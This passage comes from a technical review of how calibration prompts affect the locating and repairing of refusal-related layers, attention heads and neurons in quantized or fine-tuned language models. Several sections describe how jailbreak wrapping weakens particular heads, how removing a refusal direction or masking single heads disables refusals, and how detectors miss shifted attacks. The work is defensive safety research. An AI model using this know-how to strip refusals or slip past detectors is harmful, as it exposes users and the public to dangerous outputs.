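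| Yi-1.5-9B | 50.0% | Group-64 | 19.9% | 5.4% | 72.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 88.9% | Group-64 | 10.2% | 4.2% | 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 76.9% | Group-64 | 15.2% | 7.3% | 52.0% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 70.0% | Group-64 | 0.8% | 0.2% | – |

Eight of the nine models recovered between 52% and 98% of their lost refusals. LLaMA had only four flips, and the repair reduced them to one.

These improvements are large, but they are weak evidence that the layer ranking is accurate. Seven of the nine models received Group-64 on every layer, so an engineer who always used Group-64 would have made the same choice for them without the diagnosis. The diagnosis made a difference only for Phi and Qwen. Phi's repair kept 15 of its 32 layers at 16 bits, which increased the cache's memory by 47%. Group-64 lowered Qwen's flip rate only from 90.3% to 88.2%, so the protocol is mainly useful for identifying models like Qwen,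 which Group-64 barely helps.

Xu and colleagues also tried the protocol on OLMo-2-7B, which they had not used to develop it. The 20-prompt step produced no flips, so they measured PCR on all 63 prompts and got 100%. Group-64 then reduced the flip rate on 200 AdvBench prompts from 58% to zero. In the scan, the critical layer, layer 13, had six flips and the runner-up had five. A tie or a reversal would not have mattered, provided that PCR at the other layer was also high, because Group-64 treats all layers alike.

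### How much PCR varies with the choice of 20 prompts

The 20 prompts are always the first 20 in the file, which are the 19 direct requests and one privacy prompt. Using a fixed set makes the calculation reproducible, but it is only one sample. Xu and colleagues report identical results across three random seeds, but this doesn't show how the results would vary with different prompts, because they used the same prompts each time. Changing the seed also had no effect on the output, because at their settings the model always writes the most probable next token.

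Their bootstrap does vary the prompts. For each of five models, they drew 1,000 subsets of 20 prompts from the AdvBench prompts that model had refused, and recalculated PCR at the critical layer. PCR is undefined when a subset has no per-tensor flips, because the calculation would divide by zero.

| Model | Expected flips per subset | Undefined subsets | Median PCR | 5–95% range | PCR from all refusals |
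|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 17 | 0% | 75.0% | 53.8–89.5% | 74.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.5 | 1.2% | 66.7% | 0–100% | 64.4% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 4 | 0.4% | 100% | 80–100% | 98.1% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.6 | 54.3% | 100% | 0–100% | 73.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.04 | 95.8% | 100% | 100–100% | 100% |

Xu and colleagues point out that for Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek the median is within three percentage points of the full-sample value, so the estimate is centred in about the right place. But an engineer has one set of 20 prompts, not the median of 1,000, and the range is a better guide to what that set might give. Mistral's range covers every row of the repair table. With four per-tensor flips, the only PCR values near the 70% threshold are 50% and 75%, so one prompt can move the model across it.

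DeepSeek has about as few flips as Mistral, yet its range is much narrower. Per-channel quantization prevents nearly all of its flips, so almost any subset gives a value close to 100%. A small sample can be enough when the true value is far from a threshold.

The real calibration set may be noisier than the bootstrap suggests. Every prompt in a bootstrap subset is one the model originally refused, but Mistral refuses only 13 of the 19 direct requests at full precision. Its 20-prompt estimate is therefore based on at most 14 refusals.

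To deal with this uncertainty, Xu and colleagues recommend calculating a bootstrap interval for PCR and adding prompts whenever the interval crosses a threshold. This extends their earlier rule of increasing from 20 prompts to 50 if the first 20 produced no flips, as happened with Mixtral and Yi-1.5-34B.

The rule is sensible, and on these figures it would call for more prompts for Qwen, Mistral and LLaMA, possibly many more. By a simple binomial calculation, even using all 328 of Mistral's refusals on AdvBench would leave a 5–95% range of roughly 55% to 74%, which includes the 70% threshold.

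Gemma shows that the rule is incomplete. Its interval doesn't cross a threshold, but only one of its 515 refusals flipped, so every subset with a defined PCR contains that same prompt. An engineer would also need to check the share of subsets where PCR is undefined. Xu and colleagues argue that PCR matters little for LLaMA and Gemma because the layer scan already shows how little damage there is. This is reasonable for LLaMA at 4 bits, but Gemma loses 91.8% of its refusals at 2 bits. The bootstrap used 3 bits, where Gemma loses almost none. A separate test on 200 prompts does support Gemma's high PCR, since 21.3% of its refusals flipped and per-channel quantization prevented all of those flips.

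### Whether the scan finds the same critical layer

PCR depends on the layer at which the engineer measures it. Xu and colleagues compared the critical layer from their 63 prompts with the one from AdvBench in five models:

| Model | Critical layer, 63 prompts | Flips | Critical layer, AdvBench | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0 | 33 of 48 | 0 | 427 of 515 |
| Mistral-7B | 3 | 13 of 38 | 3 | 73 of 328 |
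| DeepSeek-7B | 1 | 16 of 48 | 1 | 86 of 488 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 3 | 10 of 51 | 3 | 15 of 484 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 31 | 8 of 34 | no clear peak | at most 28 of 478 |

Four of the five layers agree, which is very unlikely to happen by chance with about 30 layers to choose from. The two collections of prompts were also written differently, which makes this a harder test than drawing both samples from one collection.

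Yi is the exception. Layer 12 had the most flips on AdvBench, narrowly ahead of layer 8, and layer 31 tied for ninth. Layer 31's lead in the small scan may have been partly luck. Xu and colleagues treat the lack of a peak as confirmation that Yi's safety is spread over many layers. They add that for such a model the protocol would raise the number of bits instead of protecting particular layers, so it wouldn't matter which layer is critical. But they report a different repair for Yi, Group-64, which depends on which layer is critical only through PCR.

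Other critical layers were identified from even fewer flips. Gemma's had three flips out of 56 refusals. Mistral-Small's had four under per-tensor quantization and one under per-channel, which gives a PCR of 75%. A second per-channel flip would have lowered the PCR to 50% and changed the recommended repair.

Below the top layer, the rankings agree much less. Xu and colleagues give complete flip counts on both prompt sets for Qwen and LLaMA, and the Spearman's rho calculated from these counts is 0.58 for Qwen and 0.35 for LLaMA. In LLaMA, layer 9 came second on the small set with seven flips but had only three among AdvBench's 484 refusals. Layer 10 came second on AdvBench but had two flips on the small set. An engineer would have chosen the same layer from either set when protecting only the critical layer, but different pairs when protecting two.

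The number of affected layers, those with flip rates above 10%, is also unstable. In Yi, it fell from 33 of 48 layers on the 63 prompts to none on AdvBench. In Qwen, it fell from eight to two. Four of Qwen's original eight layers had five flips out of 48 (10.4%), so one fewer flip in each would have halved the count.

### Changing the quantizer changes the ranking

The scan uses per-tensor quantization because its coarse rounding makes weak points easier to see. Deployed models more commonly use per-token quantization, which gives each token its own spacing. Xu and colleagues repeated the scan with the per-token method on the same 520 prompts, so sampling different prompts can't explain the changes. Spearman's rho between the two rankings was 0.42 for Qwen and 0.50 for Mistral. The two top-five lists shared two layers for Qwen (IoU 0.25) and three for Mistral (IoU 0.43).

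Under per-token quantization, layer 0 still had by far the most flips in Qwen, but layer 27, which came second with 290 flips under per-tensor quantization, had none. In Mistral, layer 5 replaced layer 3 at the top. Xu and colleagues say layer 3 stayed second, although their figures show at least four layers above it.

They attribute the moderate correlations to a deliberately harsh diagnostic. That is plausible, and most of Qwen's layers had so few flips that their order hardly matters. But an engineer needs to know which layers are fragile in the deployed model. Adding prompts to a per-tensor scan would estimate the per-tensor ranking more precisely, and layer 27 would still be near the top.

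### When PCR crosses a threshold

PCR also changes between the two sets of prompts, and the two models cross the 70% threshold in opposite directions. Qwen's PCR rises from 54.5% on the 63 prompts to 74.2% on AdvBench, while Mistral's falls from 76.9% to 64.4%. (The flip counts published for Mistral, 22 against 73, give 69.9% instead of 64.4%, still just below the threshold.) Yet Xu and colleagues report that the prescriptions stay the same.

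The explanation seems to lie partly in how they judge a prediction. In their main test, they calculated PCR on a small calibration set for each of ten models and again on 200 AdvBench prompts. In a note on Mixtral, they treat the prescription as unchanged because both values are above 30%. By that standard all ten predictions were correct. But no model in the study had a PCR below 30% on any full set of prompts, so a rule that put every model above 30% would have scored ten out of ten as well. The test says nothing about the threshold at 70%, which three of the ten models crossed:

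| Model | PCR on calibration prompts | PCR on 200 AdvBench prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 70.6% | 51.5% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 50.0% | 89.9% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 40.0% | 88.9% |

Some of these shifts may come from different test conditions. In the 200-prompt test, all of LLaMA's refusals flipped, compared with 3.1% at the same layer in the AdvBench scan, so the quantization must have been much harsher.

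Xu and colleagues' repairs don't follow the published thresholds closely either. For a PCR between 30% and 70%, the table prescribes a combination of Group-64 and 16-bit layers. Qwen and Phi received only 16-bit layers, and Yi received only Group-64. The recovery figures therefore show that each model had an effective repair, but not that the thresholds would have selected it.

Two of Qwen's layers have flip rates above 20% on both sets of prompts, so following the instructions literally with a PCR of 74.2% leads to Group-64 alone, with which Qwen still loses 88.2% of its refusals. A PCR of 54.5% leads to Group-64 with layer 0 at 16 bits. Xu and colleagues didn't test that combination, but keeping layer 0 at 16 bits without Group-64 lowered the flip rate to 5.4%. Two engineers using different calibration prompts could therefore follow the same instructions and end up with one model that loses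 most of its refusals and another that keeps nearly all of them. The flip rates are measured, but the engineers' choices are inferred from the published table.

The choice of layers matters less for Mistral. Group-64 alone gave a flip rate of 7.3%. The closest tested combination, with three layers at 16 bits and Group-64 elsewhere, gave 10.7%, and the confidence intervals overlap.

### Protecting more layers can make a model less safe

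Even a perfect ranking would not settle how many layers to protect. Xu and colleagues kept successive layers of Qwen at 16 bits, quantized the rest to 4 bits, and counted the flips:

| Layers at 16 bits | Flips, 63-prompt set (of 48) | Flips, AdvBench (of 515) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 34 | 465 |
| 0 | 16 | 28 |
| 0–1 | 5 | 10 |
| 0–2 | 4 | 3 |
| 0–3 | 8 | 30 |
| 0–4 | 6 | 6 |

Adding layer 3 to the protected group raised the number of flips from 4 to 8 on the small set, which could easily be noise. On AdvBench the number rose from 3 to 30, which is far too large an increase to be chance. Xu and colleagues suggest that a quantized layer performs badly when it receives unusually precise input from the layer before it. They did not test this explanation, and it would also have to account for the improvement when layer 4 is added to the group.

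The scan gave little reason to protect layer 1. Eight other layers had more flips on the small set, and layer 1 had none on AdvBench. Yet protecting layers 0 and 1 left five flips out of 48, while protecting the two top-ranked layers, 0 and 27, left 11. The scan quantizes one layer at a time, so it can't measure how layers behave in combination, no matter how many prompts the engineer uses.

In Mistral, protecting layer 3 alone left 34 flips out of 328, compared with 50 without protection. Protecting layers 2, 3 and 4 left 45. Xu and colleagues chose those three layers using a preliminary classification of the model's answers as refusals or compliance. With their final classifier, layers 3, 5 and 8 ranked highest, so two of the three selected layers changed even though the prompts were the same.

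They recommend trying several protected groups before deployment and measuring the flip rate of each. This compares the repairs directly, so a wrong ranking does less harm as long as a good group is among those tried. The comparison still needs enough prompts to tell the groups apart. On the small set, protecting layers 0–2 beat protecting layers 0–1 by a single flip.

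## When deployment attacks differ from the calibration prompts

Adding calibration prompts makes a ranking more precise, but it can't correct for differences in kind between those prompts and the ones the deployed model receives. A component that matters for refusing a plain harmful request may contribute much less when the request is disguised.

### Sampling error and shift error

Divide all possible prompts into types, such as plain requests, role play and requests in other languages. If component c has an average score $\mu_{c,t}$ on prompts of type t, and that type makes up a share $\pi_t$ of the prompts, the component's overall score is

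$$\theta_c(\pi)=\sum_t \pi_t\,\mu_{c,t}$$

The calibration set has shares $\pi^{\text{cal}}$, while the prompts that reach the deployed model have shares $\pi^{\text{dep}}$. For a score that is an average over n independent prompts, with variance σ² from prompt to prompt, the expected squared error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+\Big(\sum_t\big(\pi^{\text{cal}}_t-\pi^{\text{dep}}_t\big)\,\mu_{c,t}\Big)^2$$

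The first term is sampling error, which shrinks as n grows. The second is shift error, which comes from scoring on the wrong mix of prompts. Shift error does not depend on n, so adding more prompts of the same kind leaves it unchanged. It alters a ranking only if it affects components differently. If disguise lowered every component's score by the same amount, the order would stay the same.

In an invented example with two attention heads, head A averages 0.50 on plain requests and 0.10 on disguised ones, while head B averages 0.40 and 0.30.

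| Share of disguised requests | Head A | Head B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.40 | A |
| 25% | 0.40 | 0.375 | A |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.35 | B |

The order reverses when the share of disguised requests passes one third. Suppose that half of the requests to the deployed model are disguised, so B should rank first, and that the difference between the two heads' scores has a standard deviation of 0.5 within each type. The chance that an engineer ranks A first by mistake is then:

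| Calibration prompts | All plain | Half plain, half disguised |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 81% | 33% |
| 128 | 99% | 13% |
| 500 | over 99.99% | 1% |

If the calibration set contains only plain prompts, enlarging it makes the mistake more likely, because B is less often ahead by chance. The engineer would not detect this problem by bootstrapping the plain prompts.

### How deployed models' prompts differ

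The harmful prompts used for calibration are often blunt. For example, *Unraveling LLM Jailbreaks Through Safety Knowledge Neurons* uses 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 100 harmless prompts to locate safety neurons. The AdvBench prompts state a harmful aim openly in about one sentence of English.

Someone trying to get a harmful answer from a deployed model may claim an innocent purpose or ask the model to play a character. They may also spread the request over several turns, write it in a language that safety training barely covered, or place it inside a long document. Jailbreaks often combine several of these methods.

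Such changes can alter a component's score even when the underlying request stays the same. Many methods read activations at the end of the prompt, where they depend on all the preceding text. In a later turn, that text includes the model's own earlier answers, and in a long prompt, each attention head divides its attention among more tokens. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured part of this effect in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*. When they wrapped requests in jailbreak text, the share of attention going to the system region, a fixed stretch at the start of the input, fell from 0.383 to 0.225.

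The subject of a request can matter too, as the earlier comparison of harm categories showed for Wanda.

### Weaker and more variable signals

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAS*, provide measurements from which one can estimate both kinds of error. Their Refusal Alignment Score compares a model's activations with a refusal direction. This is the difference between a safety-trained model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, treated as a direction in the space of activations. They normally use 11 prompts of each type. To see how much that small number matters, they built pools of 200 prompts per type and drew random samples from each pool 1,000 times, keeping the direction fixed. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

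| Type of prompt | Average alignment, all 200 | Standard deviation of the average, 11 prompts | Standard deviation, 1 prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | −0.383 | 0.015 | 0.053 |
| Plain harmful | 0.370 | 0.018 | 0.062 |
| Jailbreak | 0.229 | 0.042 | 0.147 |

Estimating the model's alignment on jailbreaks from 11 plain harmful prompts would give a sampling error of about 0.018 and a shift error of 0.14, roughly eight times as large. Adding plain prompts would reduce only the sampling error.

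Jailbreak prompts also varied much more than plain ones. Estimating their average as precisely as that of 11 plain prompts would take about 60 jailbreak prompts. They probably vary more because they include several types of framing, such as role play and academic pretexts, each with its own average. These figures are based on averages over nine layers of one model, not scores for separate components, so they don't show how often a ranking would change. But if single components vary in the same way, a calibration set large enough for plain requests will be too small for disguised ones.

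### Attention heads under attack

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, compared attention heads directly. They scored each head by how far its output at the last token points along the refusal direction:

$$s_h=\frac{|O_h\cdot r|}{\lVert r\rVert}$$

$O_h$ is the head's output and $r$ is the refusal direction. On 50 plain prompts from AdvBench, the top of the ranking was very consistent in Llama-2, and some heads ranked near the top for every prompt, so an engineer checking for ranking instability would have found little.

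The combined score of the top eight heads was consistently lower on jailbreak versions of the requests than on the plain versions, and different attacks weakened different heads. One type of attack almost eliminated the contribution of a leading head while raising that of another. Uneven changes like this can reorder components, although Huang, Zhang and colleagues did not calculate how much the rankings overlapped.

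They also trained models with randomly chosen heads switched off, which spread refusal over more heads and made the models more resistant to several jailbreaks. A repair that restores only the heads ranked highest on plain prompts might leave refusal concentrated in a few heads, the problem this training was meant to fix.

The signal is only partly lost. Yin, Han and Li (2026) studied pairs of prompts in which the model refused a plain request but answered a disguised version (*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*). They identified the heads whose activity differed clearly between harmful and harmless prompts, then checked how those heads behaved under attack.

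| Model | Heads that separate harmful from harmless prompts | Steady or stronger under attack | Weaker under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 118 | 97 | 21 |
| Llama-2-7B | 82 | 62 | 20 |

Most of the heads kept responding under attack. Those that weakened were mainly in the earliest layers, and further experiments showed that weakening this minority was enough to make the models answer requests they normally refused. Average activity in the middle layers also fell, by about 28% in Llama-3 and 44% in Llama-2. A ranking based on plain prompts could therefore contain mostly heads that still work under attack, without showing how easily a few important ones fail.

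These pairs were selected from roughly 10,000 attack samples because the plain request failed and the disguised one succeeded. Only 176 samples for Llama-3 and 378 for Llama-2 met that condition.

Some components may change roles during an attack. In a case study in *NeuroBreak* (2025), which presents a tool for inspecting a model's neurons, an expert found a group of neurons that switched from suppressing harmful content to promoting it during successful jailbreaks. The expert gave these neurons and others connected to them more weight in further training, and the model then resisted all the tested attack types better. One case study can't establish how common such neurons are, but a calibration set without successful jailbreaks would not reveal the switch.

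### Recognizing harm and refusing it

Luo and colleagues tested whether an internal measure of harmfulness also predicts which attacks will succeed. They trained a classifier on the activity of 20 attention heads to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. They then had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, each in a plain and a wrapped version.

The AUROC for harmful intent is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The classifier scored wrapped harmful requests as less harmful, which lowered the AUROC from 0.936 to 0.803, yet the model answered 27% of them harmfully, up from 5% without wrapping.

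Luo and colleagues then compared the 27 successful wrapped requests with the 73 that failed. A successful request scored higher than a failed one only 22% of the time (95% confidence interval 11% to 34%). Wrapping doesn't explain this reversal, because the few plain requests that succeeded also tended to have low scores. The pattern held for several other internal measures on Llama and for Qwen, but Mistral's results were close to chance. The harmfulness labels came from automated judges, which often disagreed.

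The reversal makes sense if a model tends to refuse requests that produce a strong harmfulness signal, since the requests it answers would then be those that produce a weak one. Luo and colleagues hypothesize instead that wrapping may weaken the features the classifier uses and separately change the processes that determine whether the model complies.

The reversal matters when engineers choose calibration prompts. Wei and colleagues' safety pairs all contain refusals, and the refusal flip rate covers only prompts that the original model refused. If successful attacks tend to produce weak signals, both exclude the prompts on which the model most needs repair.

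The 20 heads still contained information about whether attacks succeeded. When Luo and colleagues trained a classifier on outcomes instead of harmfulness, it separated successful from failed attacks with an AUROC of 0.930. How a classifier used these heads therefore depended heavily on its training labels. Luo and colleagues also analyzed all 1,024 heads individually and found a strong negative relationship (rank correlation −0.85), though they treat that figure as descriptive because part of it could arise mechanically. These results add to the earlier doubt about ranking components by how well they recognize harmful prompts.

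### Detectors and safety screens

Jailbreak detectors and safety screens are related to the ranked repairs but are separate systems. A detector flags suspicious prompts without changing the model's weights. Like the repairs, it depends on a limited set of examples, and researchers have measured what happens when those examples differ from the prompts it later receives.

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors that read a model's internal signals. It used 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, to set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts. One detector, MTK, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model.

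MTK's threshold was set again with equally small samples of real-user prompts to test whether the small size of the calibration set caused the false alarms. The false-alarm rate was lower than with the Dolly threshold, so the difference came from the kind of prompt rather than the number of prompts.

When the threshold was corrected by setting it on real-user prompts instead of Dolly, the average detection rate of a detector based on a linear probe of Llama-2 fell from 95.4% to 70.5% across twelve families of attack. The Dolly threshold had made the detector look more effective than it would be at an acceptable false-alarm rate.

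Tehabsim and colleagues also changed the examples that determine a detector's scores, which is closer to changing a repair's calibration set. The detector, MTK, compares each new prompt with 800 harmful and 800 harmless reference prompts. The researchers replaced 200 of the harmful prompts with ones resembling one family of attack, then reset the threshold. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful prompts.

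| Model | Target family detected, original references | After ordinary replacement | After targeted replacement | Other eleven families, original to targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% | 0.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% to 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% to 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 35.7% | 32.4% | 47.2% to 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 0.9% | 100% | 56.3% to 49.2% |

On three models, including examples of the attack among the reference prompts greatly improved detection of that attack but slightly reduced detection of others. On Mistral, detection got worse for both that attack and the others. The number of reference prompts stayed the same, so their content caused these changes. Adding unfamiliar attacks to a repair's calibration set could similarly help with some prompts at the expense of others, but that is an inference from a different kind of system.

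Luo and colleagues separate three ways in which a detector can fail on new prompts. Its scores may no longer rank harmful prompts above harmless ones, they may rank prompts correctly but be inaccurate as probabilities, or they may remain sound on both counts while the old threshold no longer works. When they moved their harmfulness classifier from its original test data to WildJailbreak, a collection of adversarial prompts, its AUROC fell from 0.985 to 0.850. With the threshold unchanged, its F1 score, which reflects both false alarms and missed prompts, fell further, from 0.925 to 0.559. Choosing a new threshold with some labelled WildJailbreak prompts raised F1 to 0.664. When they encoded both harmful and harmless prompts so that neither could be read as ordinary text, the AUROC dropped to about 0.5, and no threshold could separate the two groups.

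A repair that always selects the top 5% of components doesn't use a fixed score threshold, but it still depends on how the components are ranked. The layer-protection protocol in the previous section depends on both the ranking of the layers and fixed thresholds.

Performance on the original prompts also did not predict which classifiers would work well on new ones. Two linear classifiers matched the main one on the original data, with AUROCs near 0.98. On the shifted data, their average AUROCs fell to 0.55 and 0.64, while that of the main classifier, an ensemble of decision trees, fell to 0.75. NeST also ranks neurons with a simple probe, so its high agreement between two collections of plain requests is limited evidence about disguised requests.

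Safety screens raise a similar concern. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, designed a quick screen that checks for changes in how a quantized model words its refusals. It flagged all ten cases in which refusal rates had fallen by 11 to 68 percentage points while text quality held up, and it put 23 of the 45 quantized models in a low-risk group. Kadadekar chose the cutoffs on those same models and warns that the screen should be recalibrated for other models or quantization methods, but didn't measure how badly the original cutoffs would perform on them.

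### Testing repairs on unfamiliar attacks

An engineer can measure how distribution shift affects a repair by calibrating it on some families of attack and comparing its success on those families with its success on others. Many evaluations instead test on new prompts from the sources used for calibration.

*Safety Direction Adapter* describes a repair that strengthens a refusal direction throughout the model instead of selecting top-ranked components. It uses about 60% of each benchmark's prompts to calculate the direction and the other 40% to test the result. The benchmarks include jailbreaks, so the calibration data is more varied than plain requests alone, but the test jailbreaks come from the same collection. The paper presents its recovery figures as evidence of generalization within each benchmark, not to a different distribution of prompts, and excludes attacks optimized against the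 repaired model. It also reports that replacing only the harmless calibration prompts can reverse the repair's effect on over-refusal and general ability in some models.

*Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a model's quantization settings so that its activations on harmful and harmless prompts move further apart. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, fine-tuned on data that was 10% harmful, this lowered the rate of harmful answers from 44.2% to 8.7%. The main experiments measure safety on plain requests from AdvBench, so the improvement may not carry over to disguised requests.

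Neither evaluation measures the gap between familiar and unfamiliar attacks. Seth and colleagues' results for their credit model come closer, since the repair worked much better on general requests than on adversarial lending prompts. However, the original model refused few of the lending prompts even before fine-tuning, so the difference partly reflects an existing weakness.

The closest evidence on the size of this gap again comes from classifiers. Luo and colleagues' outcome classifier had an AUROC of 0.930 when its training data included the same types of wrapper as the test. This fell to 0.875 (confidence interval 0.800 to 0.939) when they held one type out of training and tested on it. The loss was modest, but the held-out wrappers were still fairly similar templates. Luo and colleagues also cite earlier work in which classifiers trained to predict successful attacks did worse than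 chance on new attack families.

### The case for plain prompts

Plain harmful prompts may be enough for calibration. If all refusals depend on the same internal mechanism, an engineer can find it with whichever prompts activate it most clearly. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarizes the research behind this view. Early experiments found that removing a single direction from a model's activations made it less likely to refuse harmful requests, while adding that direction made it refuse harmless ones.

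The direction seems to change fairly little with the choice of plain prompts. When Huang, Chen and colleagues calculated it from five separate sets, each with 11 harmful and 11 harmless prompts, the average cosine similarity between the results was 0.94, where 1 means the same direction.

Refusal directions also transfer between some languages. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports that these directions are nearly parallel across the languages it examines. Removing a direction derived from German, Chinese or Thai prompts made models answer around 90% or more of harmful requests, whatever the language of the request.

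*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) repeats the experiment with languages that have less training data. Directions from English and Belarusian worked across all the languages tested, but those from Bashkir and Tajik had no measurable effect, even on requests in those two languages. The paper attributes this to a signal that is too weak or noisy in languages where the model is poorly aligned. This is good evidence for including plain English prompts in a calibration set, since prompts that a model rarely refuses may reveal little about how it refuses.

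Yin and colleagues selected internal signals by how well they separated harmful from harmless prompts, then used those signals to detect harmful requests in WildJailbreak. On Qwen-7B, this gave an F1 score of 0.907, compared with 0.483 when they used the model's refusals as the detector. The signals identified many harmful requests that the model went on to answer.

That result also shows the argument's main weakness, because the model recognized harm but did not refuse. *Minionese* describes later research that found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and other work that found many directions that can control refusal. Even if a single direction controlled refusal, the changes in Huang, Zhang and colleagues' head scores suggest that different heads could contribute to it on different prompts, so the ranking of heads could change while the direction stayed the same.

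Whether plain prompts are enough therefore depends on what the repair is meant to fix. If fine-tuning or compression has damaged components that all refusals share, plain prompts may locate the damage well, and repairing it could also restore the model's original resistance to disguised requests. If disguised requests succeed because they fail to activate those components, restoring them won't stop the attacks. This second problem can be large. *ASCENT* (2026), which proposes a safer fine-tuning method, reports that attacks on its "Original" baseline succeed between 29% and 59% of the time, averaged over four models, on WildJailbreak and four other kinds of attack.

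## How much the repaired model's safety varies with the calibration draw

Repairs based on different calibration sets may target different components and still produce equally safe models. The difference in safety depends on what the components repaired in only one of the models contribute, and on how close the model already was to answering harmful requests.

### When a different selection changes safety

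If two components contribute equally to refusal, it makes no difference which one a repair restores. It also makes little difference if the model can refuse with either one. The choice matters much more when the repair misses a component whose function no other component can perform. Zhou and colleagues disabled many refusals by masking one attention head per query, so a repair that missed such a head might achieve very little.

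The same loss of refusal signal can also affect models very differently. Suppose that a model refuses a harmful prompt whenever its refusal signal exceeds a threshold, and that the signal minus the threshold is normally distributed across prompts with mean μ and standard deviation 1. If a swap weakens the signal by δ on every prompt, the attack success rate rises from Φ(−μ) to Φ(δ − μ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so the size of the increase depends on μ as well as δ.

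| Attack success rate before the swap | After a small loss, δ = 0.1 | After a large loss, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| 10% | 11.9% | 38.9% |
| 50% | 54.0% | 84.1% |

Losing a fairly important component does little harm to a model that refuses nearly everything by a wide margin, but it does much more harm to a model with many prompts near the threshold. A model that needs repair is more likely to have many prompts there.

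In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) show that training can create redundancy. They rank neurons by how differently they respond to closely matched harmful and harmless prompts. They then switch off more and more of the top-ranked neurons while training the model to keep refusing, and switch them all back on at the end. They tested the result on Gemma-2-2B-IT by searching the trained model for safety neurons again and removing what they found in five rounds. The harmfulness score of each prompt's most harmful answer across the rounds averaged 0.23 out of 1, compared with 0.71 for the original model. Ten more rounds of removal raised the average only to 0.27.

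The original model therefore depended heavily on its top-ranked neurons, while the trained model had other ways to refuse. Ranking errors would probably do less damage in the trained model, but Dashtbani and Dmitrienko did not test this by repairing the model with different selections.

### Replacing the selected components with random ones

Repairing the same number of randomly chosen components is one way to test how much the selection matters. Yu, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran this control in *SafeNexus* on models that accept text, images and audio. For each kind of input, they used 472 jailbreak prompts and 1,000 harmless ones to find neurons that ranked in the top 3% of their layer on the jailbreak prompts but not on the harmless ones. They then trained only the neurons that met this test for all three kinds of input, about 0.05% of the language model's parameters, so that the model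 would give safe answers.

| Model and test | Attack success rate, no repair | Random neurons trained | Selected neurons trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Omni-SafetyBench | 29.1% | 21.0% | 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Lingua-SafetyBench | 29.7% | 25.1% | 12.5% |
| VITA-1.5, Omni-SafetyBench | 27.7% | 17.9% | 1.6% |
| VITA-1.5, Lingua-SafetyBench | 33.7% | 28.5% | 10.2% |

Training random neurons instead of the selected ones gave between 22% and 38% of the improvement, so the training helps somewhat whichever neurons it updates, but most of the improvement depended on the selection. Neurons that contribute almost nothing to a model's existing refusals can evidently still help it learn new ones. On Omni-SafetyBench, masking random neurons raised Qwen's attack success rate only from 29.1% to 30.4%, while masking the selected ones raised it to 45.2%. A masking test alone would therefore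 have understated how much random neurons can help in training.

The control also gives a rough estimate of how much a redraw could matter. On Omni-SafetyBench, Qwen's attack success rate was 16.4 points higher with random neurons than with selected ones. If a second calibration set produced a selection with an IoU of 0.6 with the first, a quarter of the neurons would be different. If those replacements were no better than random neurons, and every neuron mattered equally, the attack success rate would rise by about 4 points. The rise should be smaller in practice, because most of the replacements would have ranked just below the cutoff in the first selection. It could still exceed 4 points if the missing quarter included a few critical neurons. Yu and colleagues did not redraw their prompts, and they report no spread for either group of neurons.

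One version of the repair amplifies the selected neurons in VITA instead of training them. With this version, the attack success rate fell as the share of neurons considered in each layer rose from 1% to 5%, then rose again at larger shares. Adding lower-ranked neurons can therefore make a repair worse.

Selection mattered even more in Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's control experiment. Ordinary safety training, with no neurons switched off, lowered Gemma's harmfulness score under attack from 0.71 to 0.52. Switching off random neurons during training gave 0.50, and switching off the top-ranked ones gave 0.23. Switching off random subsets of the identified safety neurons, and changing the subset as training went on, gave scores between 0.31 and 0.41. Finding the right group therefore mattered more than how they used the neurons within it. They acknowledge that the group is imperfect, since detection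 methods miss some safety neurons and include some unrelated ones.

### Where the variation in a measured rate comes from

A repaired model's measured attack success rate depends on the calibration draw, the test prompts, the answers the model happens to write, and how the judge scores those answers. Any of these can make two repairs look different.

The effect of the test prompts is the easiest to calculate. With n independent prompts and a true rate p, the standard error is

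$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a model's true rate is 10%, the rate measured on 200 prompts has a standard error of 2.1 percentage points, so measured rates between about 6% and 14% would be unsurprising. If an engineer tests two repaired models with this true rate on separate samples of 200 prompts, the difference between their measured rates has a standard error of 3.0 points.

Part of that error comes from decoding, the process of choosing each token. If the model always writes the most probable token, the same prompt normally gives the same answer. If it samples, prompt i obtains a harmful answer with some probability $p_i$, and the variance splits into two parts:

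$$p(1-p)=\operatorname{Var}(p_i)+\mathbb{E}\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big]$$

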